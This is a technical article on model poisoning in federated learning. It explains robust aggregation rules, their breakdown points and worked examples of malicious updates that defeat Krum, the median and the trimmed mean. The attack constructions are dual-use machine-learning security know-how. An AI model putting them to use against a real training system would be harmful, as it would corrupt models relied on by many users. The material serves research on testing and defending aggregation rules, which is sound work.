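# Model poisoning in federated learning with the maximum tolerated number of malicious clients

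## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as the users of a phone keyboard or a group of hospitals. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model to a central server. The server combines the changes into a new model and sends it out again. Because the data never reaches the server, the server cannot check whether a client did the training at all. An attacker who controls a client can therefore send a false change and damage the model for everyone, an attack called model poisoning.

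Ordinary federated learning averages the clients' changes to the model, and a single false change can ruin the average. Researchers have proposed robust aggregation rules that limit the influence of outliers, but each rule's guarantee holds only while malicious clients make up less than a certain share of the total. One way to test a rule is to let the attacker control as many clients as the guarantee allows. This is a severe test because the limit for several rules is close to half of all clients.

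### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for phones and tablets, where the useful data, such as photos or everything a person types (including passwords), is often too private or too large to upload. Training proceeds in rounds of four steps each.

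1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model, a vector $w_t$ that holds all of the model's parameters.
2. Each chosen client $i$ runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, works out which way the parameters must move to reduce the error on that batch, takes a small step that way and goes on to the next batch. After one or more passes through the data it has a local model $w_i$.
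3. The client sends the server its update, $u_i = w_i - w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the global model.

With $n$ clients in the round and $|D_i|$ training examples on client $i$, the last step is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,u_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|D_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}|D_j|}.$$

McMahan and colleagues call this federated averaging. In their version the client returns the whole local model instead of the difference, which is equivalent because the weights add up to one. If every client takes one step on all of its data, the update is effectively a gradient, and much of the theory on poisoning deals with this simpler case.

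The same paper mentions clients that "send corrupted updates" as a practical problem but leaves them out of its scope. It also points out that the server does not need to know who sent an update, so clients could send theirs through an anonymising network such as Tor. This helps privacy but makes it hard for the server to trace or exclude a client that misbehaves.

*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes two types of federated system, cross-device and cross-silo. A cross-device system may have millions of clients, mostly phones, and the server samples a small number of them each round. A cross-silo system has tens to hundreds of clients, typically institutions, and all of them take part in every round. When the server samples clients, the number of malicious ones in a round depends on chance. If an attacker controls 680 of 3,400 phones and the server samples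 60 per round, the sample will include 12 of the attacker's phones on average.

### How one client moves an average

Suppose five clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. Four benign clients send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4. The fifth client is malicious, and the attacker wants the average to be −10. This requires a total of −50, so the fifth client sends −54, and the server computes (4 − 54)/5 = −10. If the fifth client sent −4 instead, the average would be zero and the model would not change in that round.

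Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general statement. For any weighted sum in which every client has a non-zero weight, and for any vector $U$ that the attacker prefers, client $n$ can force the result to be exactly $U$ by sending

$$u_n = \frac{1}{p_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} p_i\,u_i\Big).$$

Adding benign clients does not help, because the attacker only has to multiply by a larger factor (a thousand if there are a thousand clients instead of five). Keeping the benign updates secret does not help much either. The formula uses them, but an attacker who has to guess them misses $U$ only by the error in the guess.

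A robust rule has to handle malicious updates of moderate size as well as obvious outliers, such as a −54 among values near 1, which a server could simply discard. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that these moderate updates are hard to detect and can still reduce accuracy considerably, even when few clients send them.

### Kinds of poisoning, and how to measure the damage

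In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples on a malicious client, for instance by swapping their labels, and the client then trains normally and sends the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and picks the update directly. Model poisoning is stronger because the attacker can copy any update that bad data would produce, whereas it is hard to find bad data that produces a given update. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) compares the two and concludes that model poisoning subsumes data poisoning that relies on false labels.

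Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack, which Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) call an availability attack in *Cronus*, lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model fail only on inputs the attacker chooses. Backdoor attacks are targeted attacks in which the model misbehaves when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image.

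Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider untargeted attacks the more severe threat because they can cripple a model completely. This is debatable, since an operator will notice a model that fails on everything but may never notice a backdoor. The number of malicious clients matters most for untargeted attacks, which have to degrade the whole model while the updates from every benign client counteract them. The targeted attacks in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* usually need just one malicious client, and they work even against some robust aggregation rules.

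The usual measure of an untargeted attack is its impact, which is accuracy without the attack minus accuracy under it, in percentage points. If a model reaches 85 percent without an attack and 60 percent under one, the impact is 25 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use the best global model from all rounds of training, not the last one, so their measure understates an attack that lets the model do well early and then ruins it. The impact is also limited by random guessing, which is still right 10 percent of the time with ten equally common classes, and no useful attack pushes accuracy much below that. Both accuracies come from a server that uses the same aggregation rule, so the impact leaves out any accuracy lost to the rule itself when nobody attacks.

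### The Byzantine fault model

Most work on robust aggregation takes its model of the attacker from distributed computing. In 1982 Leslie Lamport and colleagues described Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. Engineers have since used "Byzantine" for a component that may fail in any way, including crashing, sending nonsense, or sending the message that does the most harm.

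Blanchard and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. In their model, up to $m$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine. These clients may collude and may send any vector. They know the server's aggregation rule and all the benign updates before they choose their own. If a Byzantine client sends nothing, the server treats its update as zero. The server is reliable.

Assuming the worst is useful even for a population of phones, where it may seem excessive. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of this work, includes software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes of Byzantine failure, as well as deliberate attacks. A guarantee against the worst possible behaviour covers all of these, without anyone having to predict future attacks. The drawback is that a rule may fail in the model and still do well against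 every attacker who actually exists. Because the model doesn't restrict what a malicious client knows or sends, the only limit it places on an attack is the number of malicious clients, $m$.

### What the attacker knows

Later work has relaxed the assumption of full knowledge. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr ask two things about an attacker, whether they can see the benign clients' updates and whether they know which aggregation rule the server runs. The answers give four types of attacker. (The "agr" in their names for them stands for the aggregation rule.)

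| | Knows the aggregation rule | Does not know the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the benign updates** | *agr-updates*: can try out false updates against the real rule and the real benign updates | *updates-only*: knows where the benign updates lie and must stay close enough to them to pass under any likely rule |
| **Does not know the benign updates** | *agr-only*: estimates the benign updates from the data on the malicious clients, then tailors the attack to the rule | *agnostic*: has only that estimate, and no rule to tailor the attack to |

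All four attackers see the global model, because the server sends it to every client, and can send any update from the clients they control. The attacker of the Byzantine fault model is in the upper left cell. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr concede that this attacker has limited practical significance, since seeing the updates from other people's phones would take a serious breach of the system. They keep the case because it shows how severe an attack can be, and because a service provider can use it to test its own aggregation rule. It is realistic to assume that an attacker doesn't know the rule, since a company can keep it secret.

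The lower row hinders the attacker less than it appears to. An attacker who controls some clients also has their data, and can train on it properly to get a sample of benign updates. The sample improves as the attacker controls more clients, so $m$ affects the attacker's information as well as the attacker's weight in the aggregation.

### The standard aggregation rules

Yin and colleagues remark that no attacker can influence a server that always outputs zero, but such a server learns nothing. A useful aggregation rule must follow the benign updates and ignore the rest, without labels to tell them apart. The standard rules all assume that benign updates resemble one another and that a harmful update must differ from them.

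The **coordinate-wise median** treats each model parameter separately. For each parameter $k$, the server takes the median of the $n$ values that the clients sent. The resulting vector of medians need not equal any client's update.

The **trimmed mean** also works one parameter at a time. In Yin and colleagues' definition, the server sorts the values, removes a fraction $\beta$ of them from each end, and averages the rest. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr remove $m$ values from each end, so that the server could discard every malicious value even if they were all at the same end.

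**Krum** compares whole updates. Blanchard and colleagues started from an obvious idea, which is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, and showed that two colluding clients defeat it. One of them sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the updates away from the benign ones, and the other sends a vector at the new centre and wins. Krum therefore ignores distant updates when it scores a client. For each client $i$ the server finds the set $N_i$ of the $n-m-2$ other updates closest to $u_i$ and computes

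$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2 .$$

The rule outputs the update with the lowest score and breaks ties by choosing the client with the smallest identification number. Each benign client has $n-m-1$ other benign clients to choose from, so it can always fill its list of neighbours without a malicious one. Two later papers, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) and *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), count one more neighbour, which slightly raises the number of malicious clients the rule can tolerate.

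Krum uses one client's update and discards the rest, whereas **Multi-Krum** averages several. In the original version, the server runs Krum, sets the selected update aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has $c$ to average. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the updates with the lowest ones. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report that the resulting models are clearly more accurate than Krum's. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a robustness proof for the repeated version when $n$ is large, but left the faster version open. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, and show that their bounds for it are never worse than those for Krum. Calling the proof the first seems a little strong, given the earlier sketch and the 2022 paper's result for its modified version.

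**Bulyan**, introduced in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), addresses a weakness of rules that compare updates only by overall distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two benign updates differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is $\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.01^2} = 10$. A malicious client can copy the benign average in every parameter but one and put an error of nearly 10 in that one. Its update then looks no more unusual than a benign one, although the error is about a thousand times the normal difference. To prevent this, the server first uses Krum repeatedly to select $n-2m$ updates, which removes those that are far away overall. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4m$ values nearest to it, which removes outliers in individual parameters. Because it filters twice, Bulyan tolerates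 only about half as many malicious clients as Krum does.

Benign updates may not closely resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both assume that all benign clients draw their data from the same distribution. But McMahan and colleagues list it as a defining property of federated learning that the data on one person's phone is not representative of all users' data. When client data is heterogeneous, an honest client with unusual data can look like an outlier, and a malicious client is harder to detect.

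### Three rules on one set of updates

In a simple example, seven clients train a model with two parameters. Five are benign and send (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), which average to (2, 2). Two are malicious, and the server correctly assumes that $m = 2$. Both malicious clients send (−12, −12) in a crude attack, or (1, 1), close to the edge of the benign group, in a careful one.

| Server's method | Crude attack | Careful attack |
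|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−2, −2) | (1.71, 1.71) |
| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Trimmed mean, two values off each end | (1.67, 1.67) | (1.67, 1.67) |
| Krum | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

The crude attack reverses the plain average, which moves the model backwards. To compute the median, the server sorts the first coordinates into −12, −12, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and picks the fourth, which is 2. The second coordinates give the same list. The median does well here partly by luck, because three of the five benign values happen to be equal.

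The trimmed mean drops the two lowest values, −12 and −12, and the two highest, 2 and 3, then averages the remaining 1, 2 and 2. The result is still too low after the malicious values are removed, because they were all at the bottom of the list and the two values cut from the top were benign. The careful attack gets exactly the same result for this reason, since the server throws out its values too.

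Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its $7-2-2=3$ nearest neighbours. The update (2, 2) has four benign neighbours at squared distance 1, so its score is 3, and each of the other benign updates scores 5. A malicious update at (−12, −12) is at distance 0 from the other malicious update, but its next two neighbours are benign updates at squared distance 365 each. Its score is therefore 730, and Krum does not select it.

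If the attacker moves both malicious updates to (1, 1), the twin still contributes 0 to the malicious score, and the updates (1, 2) and (2, 1) contribute 1 each, for a total of 2. This is lower than the middle update's score of 3, so Krum returns the malicious vector and the step is half as long as it should be. The plain average would have done better. The malicious update still wins at (0.8, 0.8), with a score of 2.96, but at (0.75, 0.75) its score is 3.25 and Krum returns (2, 2) again.

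Krum selects the malicious update because its two identical copies are at distance zero from each other. If one malicious client is removed and the server assumes $m = 1$ among the remaining six clients, Krum still counts three neighbours, but the remaining malicious client at (1, 1) must now include (2, 2), at squared distance 2, in its sum. Its score rises to 4, so Krum no longer selects the false update that it selected when two clients sent it.

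### How many malicious clients should a test assume?

The median has a similar problem. Suppose the five benign clients stay the same and every malicious client sends (−12, −12). The first coordinate of the median is 2 with two malicious clients, as before, 1.5 with three, and 1 with four. With five, when half of the clients are malicious, it drops to −5.5. An experiment that stopped at two malicious clients would make the median look immune to the attack.

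Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean all require the server to assume how many clients are malicious. If the assumed number is too low, the attacker has more clients than the rule allows for, and if it is too high, the server discards good updates.

Researchers have tested these rules against different shares of malicious clients. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr exclude attackers with half of the clients or more, on the grounds that no rule could then work, and give the attacker 20 percent in most of their experiments. Chang and colleagues set the share for each rule to the largest value below its breakdown point, the share at which the guarantee ends, so that every rule meets "the strongest attack that they claim they can protect against". They have a good reason, because if a rule comes with a guarantee for anything under half, surviving 20 percent leaves most of the guarantee untested.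 But a failure at 49 percent may be of no practical interest if nobody can take over that share of the phones or hospitals in a real system. Evidence is therefore needed on how much accuracy the rules lose as the number of malicious clients approaches the tolerated maximum, and on whether an attacker outside the laboratory could ever control that many.

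## Theory: how many malicious clients each rule can tolerate

If half or more of the clients are malicious, no aggregation rule can guarantee anything about the model unless the server has another source of information. Below one half, the limit depends on the rule and comes from counting values, since at least one benign value must remain after the server discards everything that might be malicious.

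### The limit at one half

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter, and up to five of them may be malicious. Five send the update −1 and five send +1. The server should output −1 if the first five are benign and +1 if the other five are. It receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so its output is the same, and in at least one case that output is wrong by 1 or more. The attacker can make this error as large as they like by moving the malicious updates further from the benign ones. If the two groups are 1,000 apart, the server is wrong by at least 500 in one of the cases.

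The proof in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) also covers servers that choose at random. Suppose a rule guaranteed that, whichever five clients were benign, its output would lie within 1/2 of their value with probability at least 2/3. The guarantee would fail with probability at most 1/3 for each group of five, so with probability at least 1/3 the output would be within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible. A server that tosses a coin to choose between the two groups is right half the time, and by the same argument no rule can guarantee a higher probability.

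When most clients are benign, the two cases can't both arise. Any $n-m$ clients could be the benign ones, and two groups of that size share at least $2(n-m)-n = n-2m$ clients. Out of 100 clients, the overlap is at least two if 49 are malicious, but it can be zero if 50 are.

A definition of robustness that Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, take over from *Fixing by Mixing* shows why the overlap matters. A rule $A$ is robust to $m$ malicious clients if there is a constant $\kappa$ such that, for every set $S$ of $n-m$ updates with mean $\bar u_S$,

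$$\lVert A(u_1,\dots,u_n)-\bar u_S\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i-\bar u_S\rVert^2 .$$

If all the updates in $S$ are equal, the right-hand side is zero, so the output must equal them. When two groups of clients each send a different single value, like the five at −1 and the five at +1, the output would therefore have to equal both values. Heterogeneous data lowers the breakdown point further because the benign clients' updates then differ from one another.

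### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious ($n > 2m$). At least half of the values for a parameter are at or below the median. That is more than $m$ values, so at least one of them is benign, and the same holds for the values at or above the median. The median therefore lies between two benign values whatever the attacker sends. This no longer holds at $n = 2m$, because the median of an even number of values is the average of the middle two. If all the malicious values are at one end, one of those two is malicious, and the attacker can use it to move the median arbitrarily far.

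The trimmed mean has the same condition because the server removes $m$ values from each end, which leaves $n-2m$ values, and it needs at least one to average. If a malicious value survives trimming, at most $m-1$ of the $m$ values removed from each end are malicious. At least one removed value on each side is therefore benign, so the surviving malicious value lies within the benign range.

Yin and colleagues' theorem for the trimmed mean requires the fraction trimmed from each end, $\beta$, to satisfy $m/n \le \beta \le 1/2-\epsilon$ for some $\epsilon > 0$, where $m/n$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. If a server trims 20 of 100 values from each end, the theorem therefore covers at most 20 malicious clients, although trimming more could raise that limit to 49.

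Staying within the benign range is a weak promise. If 49 malicious clients out of 100 all send very low values, the median is the average of the two lowest benign values, and this can happen in every parameter at once. To show that training still converges to a good model, Yin and colleagues need a stronger condition for the median. With $k$ training examples per client and $d$ model parameters, it is

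$$\frac{m}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(1+nkLD)}{n-m}}+\frac{0.4748\,\gamma}{\sqrt{k}}\;\le\;\frac12-\epsilon .$$

Here $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed parameter vectors, and $\gamma$ bounds the skewness of the gradient distribution. The last two terms on the left account for chance differences between benign clients, and they lower the tolerated fraction of malicious clients below one half.

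The middle term is a serious restriction because it is below 1/2 only if there are more than four benign clients per model parameter (taking the logarithm to be at least 1). A network with a million parameters would need over four million benign clients. The trimmed-mean theorem has no such term in its condition, but it assumes that extreme gradients are rarer, and its error bound grows in proportion to $d$.

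The median can work where the theorem doesn't apply. Yin and colleagues trained a logistic regression with thousands of parameters to recognise handwritten digits on only 40 clients, two of which trained on false labels. Under this attack, the median reached 87.2 percent accuracy and plain averaging reached 76.8 percent. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 88.0 percent. The attack was mild and involved few clients, so this result is little evidence of how the median performs when nearly half the clients are malicious.

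### Krum

Krum has a slightly stricter condition, $n > 2m+2$. Blanchard and colleagues' proof is easy when Krum selects a benign update. It is harder when Krum selects a malicious one, because they must then show that this update is close to the benign ones.

The proof first bounds the scores of benign clients. A benign client's score includes the distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours and leaves out $m+1$ other clients. Only $m$ clients are malicious, so at least one of those left out is benign, and it is at least as far away as any of the neighbours. Every distance in the score is therefore at most some distance between two benign updates, even when the neighbour is malicious.

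If Krum selects a malicious update, that update's score is no higher than any benign update's, so it must be close to its own neighbours. This limits the error only if some of those neighbours are benign. Up to $m$ of the $n-m-2$ neighbours may be malicious, which leaves at least $n-2m-2$ benign ones. The error bound has $n-2m-2$ in its denominator, which must be positive, so the bound requires $n > 2m+2$.

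The seven clients in the previous section's example show what happens when the condition fails. If the attacker also takes over the client that sent (3, 2), then $m = 3$ and $2m+2 = 8$. Krum now counts only $7-3-2 = 2$ neighbours. If all three malicious clients send (−12, −12), each has two identical neighbours and therefore a score of 0, so Krum selects their update. It would do the same if they sent (−1,000,000, −1,000,000). The median and the trimmed mean both return (1, 1), which is poor but still within the benign range.

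Blanchard and colleagues left open whether their condition is tight. It is tight for odd $n$, because the same attack works whenever $n = 2m+1$. Krum then counts $m-1$ neighbours, and each malicious client has exactly $m-1$ other malicious clients to fill those places. For even $n$, the condition looks one client too strict. With $n = 2m+2$, Krum counts $m$ neighbours, so every malicious client's score includes its distance to at least one benign client, and Krum will not select a malicious update that is far from the benign ones. The proof does not cover this case because Blanchard and colleagues allow a malicious client $m$ malicious neighbours, when only $m-1$ others exist.

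The modified Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* has a guarantee for every $m < n/2$. A client's nearest $n-m$ updates, including its own, share at least $n-2m$ members with any group of $n-m$ benign updates, so a simple majority of benign clients is enough. Blanchard and colleagues require the output to point, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient, while the later guarantee keeps the output within a certain multiple of the largest distance between two benign updates.

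Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee also requires the random variation among benign updates to be small relative to the gradient, and smaller still when $m$ is larger. A server can satisfy $n > 2m+2$ and still have no guarantee if its clients' updates are too noisy.

The repeated version of Multi-Krum tolerates fewer malicious clients when the server averages several updates, because the later runs have fewer updates to choose from. Blanchard and colleagues therefore require $n-c > 2m+2$ if the server averages $c$ updates. With 100 clients and $c = 10$, the rule tolerates at most 43 malicious clients.

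### Bulyan

Each of Bulyan's two filters uses up about $2m$ updates. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the server runs Krum $n-2m-2$ times to select the updates for the second filter. It stops there because Krum needs at least $2m+3$ updates to choose from. The first run chooses from all $n$ updates, and each run removes the one it selects, so the last run chooses from exactly $2m+3$.

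The second filter discards another $2m$ values per parameter, which leaves $n-4m-2$ to average. At least one value must remain, so $n \ge 4m+3$.

The rule discards the $2m$ values farthest from the median, although at most $m$ values are malicious. If a malicious value survives, at most $m-1$ of the discarded values were malicious, so at least $m+1$ benign values were farther from the median than the survivor. This stops an attacker from hiding a large error in one parameter.

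Chang and colleagues use the version of Bulyan from the previous section, in which Krum selects $n-2m$ updates. Krum's last two runs therefore have fewer updates to choose from than its proof requires, but they still give the same limit for Bulyan.

### From conditions to whole numbers

To turn these conditions into a number of malicious clients, an experimenter can either fix the total number of clients $n$ and make some of them malicious, or fix the number of benign clients $b$ and add $m$ malicious ones, so that $n = b+m$. In the second case, Krum's condition becomes $b+m > 2m+2$, or $m < b-2$, so Krum tolerates at most $b-3$ malicious clients. Bulyan's condition becomes $b+m \ge 4m+3$, or $3m \le b-3$.

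| Rule | Condition | Maximum $m$ if $n = 100$ | Maximum $m$ for fixed $b$ | Maximum $m$ if $b = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | $n > 2m$ | 49 | $b-1$ | 99 |
| Krum | $n > 2m+2$ | 48 | $b-3$ | 97 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4m+3$ | 24 | $\lfloor (b-3)/3 \rfloor$ | 32 |

The two methods correspond to different attackers. An attacker who takes over existing clients removes a benign client for each malicious one gained, so taking over 50 of 100 clients makes half of them malicious. An attacker who registers fake clients (a Sybil attack) has to add 100 of them to a system with 100 benign clients to reach the same fraction. Which attack is harder depends on how much effort it takes to create a fake account compared with breaking into a real phone.

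Whether an experiment fixes the total number of clients $n$ or the number of benign clients $b$ affects how to read its results. With $n = 100$ and as many malicious clients as each rule tolerates, there are 51 benign clients under the median and 76 under Bulyan, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from the amount of benign data. Fixing $b$ at 100 removes that problem, but then the server combines 199 updates with the median and 132 with Bulyan.

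A server that assumes the maximum number of malicious clients also discards nearly all the values it receives. With 100 clients and $m = 49$, the trimmed mean keeps two values per parameter, and so does Bulyan with $m = 24$. Part of the accuracy loss at the limit would therefore occur even without an attacker.

Rounding can shift the maximum by one client. Chang and colleagues write the breakdown points as fractions, $(n-2)/2n$ for Krum and $(n-3)/4n$ for Bulyan, and take the largest number of malicious clients whose share is strictly below the fraction. For 100 clients this gives 48 for Krum and 24 for Bulyan, as in the table. But Bulyan's condition allows equality, so when $(n-3)/4$ is a whole number, Bulyan tolerates that many malicious clients and the strict inequality gives one too few. With 103 clients it gives 24 instead of 25, which hardly matters, but with seven clients it gives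 zero instead of one.

### When the server samples clients

All these conditions apply to the updates the server combines in one round. If the server samples its clients, $n$ and $m$ must be counted within the sample.

Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious. This is within the limit of every rule in the table, since even Bulyan tolerates 11 of 50. Now let the server sample 10 clients per round. The probability that at least five of them are malicious is

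$$\sum_{j=5}^{10}\frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{40}{10-j}}{\binom{50}{10}}=\frac{186{,}231{,}017}{10{,}272{,}278{,}170}\approx 0.018 .$$

In about 1.8 percent of rounds, malicious clients make up at least half of the sample, and no rule has a guarantee. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 84 percent. For rules with a lower limit, the share of malicious clients in the sample exceeds that limit far more often.

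| Rule | Malicious clients tolerated in a sample of 10 | Share of rounds above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 1.8% |
| Krum | 3 | 9.7% |
| Bulyan | 1 | 65% |

A single round in which malicious clients exceed the limit can ruin a model, because the attacker can then push the median as far as they like. Allouah and colleagues therefore require that no round in training exceeds the limit. They criticise an earlier analysis, by Data and Diggavi, for simply assuming that malicious clients are always less than a third of the sample. If each round samples one client, the chance of never picking a malicious one in $T$ rounds is $(1-m/n)^T$, which soon becomes negligible as $T$ grows.

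The remedy is a larger sample. Allouah and colleagues prove that for $T$ rounds to be safe with probability $p$, it is enough to sample

$$\hat n=\left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac mn\right)}\right\rceil+2$$

clients per round, or all of them if the formula gives more than $n$. The function $D(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the malicious share of the population is from one half.

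As the malicious share of the population approaches one half, $D$ goes to zero and the sample must grow very quickly. For 500 rounds and a 99 percent chance of success, the formula gives 26 clients if 10 percent of the population are malicious, 57 if 20 percent are, about 600 if 40 percent are, and about 61,000 if 49 percent are. A cross-device system with a median rule and a few dozen clients per round therefore has no guarantee close to the 49 percent that the median tolerates when every client takes part.

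The server also has to assume a larger share of malicious clients in each sample than there is among all clients. In one experiment, Allouah and colleagues had 15 malicious clients among 150 (10 percent) and sampled 26 clients per round. To be safe in all 500 rounds, the server had to configure its rule for 11 malicious clients per sample (42 percent).

The formula can require a larger sample than training needs. With 30 malicious clients among 150, it gives a minimum sample of 57, but when Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier in this setting with a variant of the trimmed mean, training failed only when the sample was below 30. They also find that increasing the sample size has diminishing returns. With 1,000 clients, a fifth of them malicious, sampling 200 per round already gives an error of the best possible order.

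If an attacker controls 680 of 3,400 phones, as in the previous section, a sample of 60 is quite safe under the median. The chance of drawing 30 or more malicious phones in a round is below two in a million, based on the mathematics behind the formula. Bulyan tolerates 14 malicious phones in a sample of 60, and about one round in five would exceed that limit.

Allouah and colleagues discuss another method, by Malinovsky and colleagues, that uses clipping to limit how far a malicious majority can move the model in a single round. The method requires all clients to participate in occasional rounds, and Allouah and colleagues argue that its error can be very large when clients have a lot of data.

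### Guarantees beyond one half

The proof at the start of this section assumes that the server must output a single answer and has only the updates to work from. Dropping either assumption makes guarantees possible with a malicious majority. Yin and colleagues suggested in 2018 that work on both possibilities in general statistics might carry over.

*LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) has the server keep a list of models instead of a single one, and guarantees only that at least one model in the list is good. This idea, called list decoding, comes from error-correcting codes. In the example with five clients at −1 and five at +1, the server would return both values.

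In each round, the server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random. The client trains the model and returns its update, and the server adds the resulting model to the list. Each client then votes for one model. Benign clients vote for the model with the lowest error on their own validation data. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The vote determines how long the list must be. With $q$ models and one new candidate, the model with the fewest votes has at most $n/(q+1)$ votes. If all $b$ benign clients vote for the same good model, it stays on the list as long as $b > n/(q+1)$, which holds when $q \ge \lfloor n/b\rfloor$. A list of two models is enough with 60 percent malicious clients, and a list of five is enough with 80 percent. With a benign majority, the list needs only one model, as in ordinary federated learning.

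Benign clients can disagree on the best model because each has only a sample of data, so the convergence theorem also requires their estimates to be reliable. With 60 percent malicious clients and a list of two, each estimate must be accurate with probability above 94 percent. The theorem also assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution, that the loss is strongly convex (which rules out neural networks), and that the server knows a lower bound on the benign share. A Sybil attacker who can keep adding accounts would undermine the last assumption.

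Training is also slow, since a round is certain to help only if the server happens to pick both the best model and a benign client. This happens in one round out of five when 60 percent of clients are malicious and there are two models, and in one out of 25 when 80 percent are malicious and there are five models.

Liu and colleagues tested LiD-FL on handwritten characters in 62 classes, with 35 clients, of which 60 percent were malicious. With LiD-FL, a convolutional network reached 71 to 73 percent accuracy under all six attacks. With the median, it reached at most 34 percent, and only 1 percent under the worst attack. Simpler defences sometimes did better against random noise. Limiting the length of each update before averaging gave 78 percent against noise, but 6 percent or less under the other five attacks. The accuracy for LiD-FL is that of the best model on its list, so it assumes that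 someone picks the right one. Liu and colleagues leave this choice to the clients. The server can't identify the right model, but a benign client can test the models on its own data, which it knows is genuine.

The method in *FLTrust* (2020) gives the server trusted data instead. The server collects a small clean "root" dataset and trains on it each round to get an update $g_0$ of its own. It then compares every client's update $g_i$ with $g_0$ by the cosine $c_i$ of the angle between them, and computes

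$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,c_i)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,c_i)\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

An update that points away from the server's own update $g_0$ has a negative cosine and gets no weight. The server rescales the others to the length of $g_0$, so a malicious client gains nothing by sending a very long vector. In the example with two groups, a server update near −1, computed from the root data, would determine which group to trust. No step depends on an honest majority. If at least one update has a positive cosine, the combined update is less than 90° from $g_0$, however many clients are malicious.

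Within that range, a malicious majority can still pull the model away from the direction of $g_0$, and the defense depends on the root data. *FLTrust* cautions that this dataset is small and may differ from the clients' data, so the server leaves $g_0$ out of the average. Liu and colleagues object that the server may have no such data in privacy-sensitive applications, and that a representative set is hard to collect. An operator with plenty of representative data would also have less need for federated learning.

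## Theory: how damage grows as the number nears the limit

Below its breakdown point, an aggregation rule limits the damage that malicious clients can do, but the limit may be too high to be of much use. Just below that point, the server's result can be further from the benign average than most benign updates are. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) is therefore too optimistic when it claims that a rule "remains accurate" as long as the malicious share of the clients in a round stays below the rule's threshold.

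### A median with 32 benign clients

Suppose 32 benign clients each send a value for a single parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker adds $m$ malicious clients, which all send a huge positive number. With $m = 8$, there are 40 values, and the median is the average of the 20th and 21st lowest. Both are benign, because the malicious values are all at the top. Without the attack, the server would have averaged the 16th and 17th lowest.

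Under Blom's standard approximation, the $i$-th lowest of 32 normal values averages about $\Phi^{-1}\big((i-0.375)/32.25\big)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This gives 0.28 for the 20th value and 0.36 for the 21st, so the median moves to about 0.32.

| Malicious clients | Share of all clients | Benign values that set the median | Average position of the median |
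|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16th and 17th | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 20th and 21st | 0.32 |
| 16 | 33% | 24th and 25th | 0.67 |
| 24 | 43% | 28th and 29th | 1.14 |
| 31 | 49% | 32nd (the largest) | 2.07 |

The median tolerates 31 malicious clients here, and its guarantee holds in every row of the table. The first eight malicious clients move the result by 0.32 standard deviations, but the last seven move it by 0.93, because benign values are sparser towards the edge of their range.

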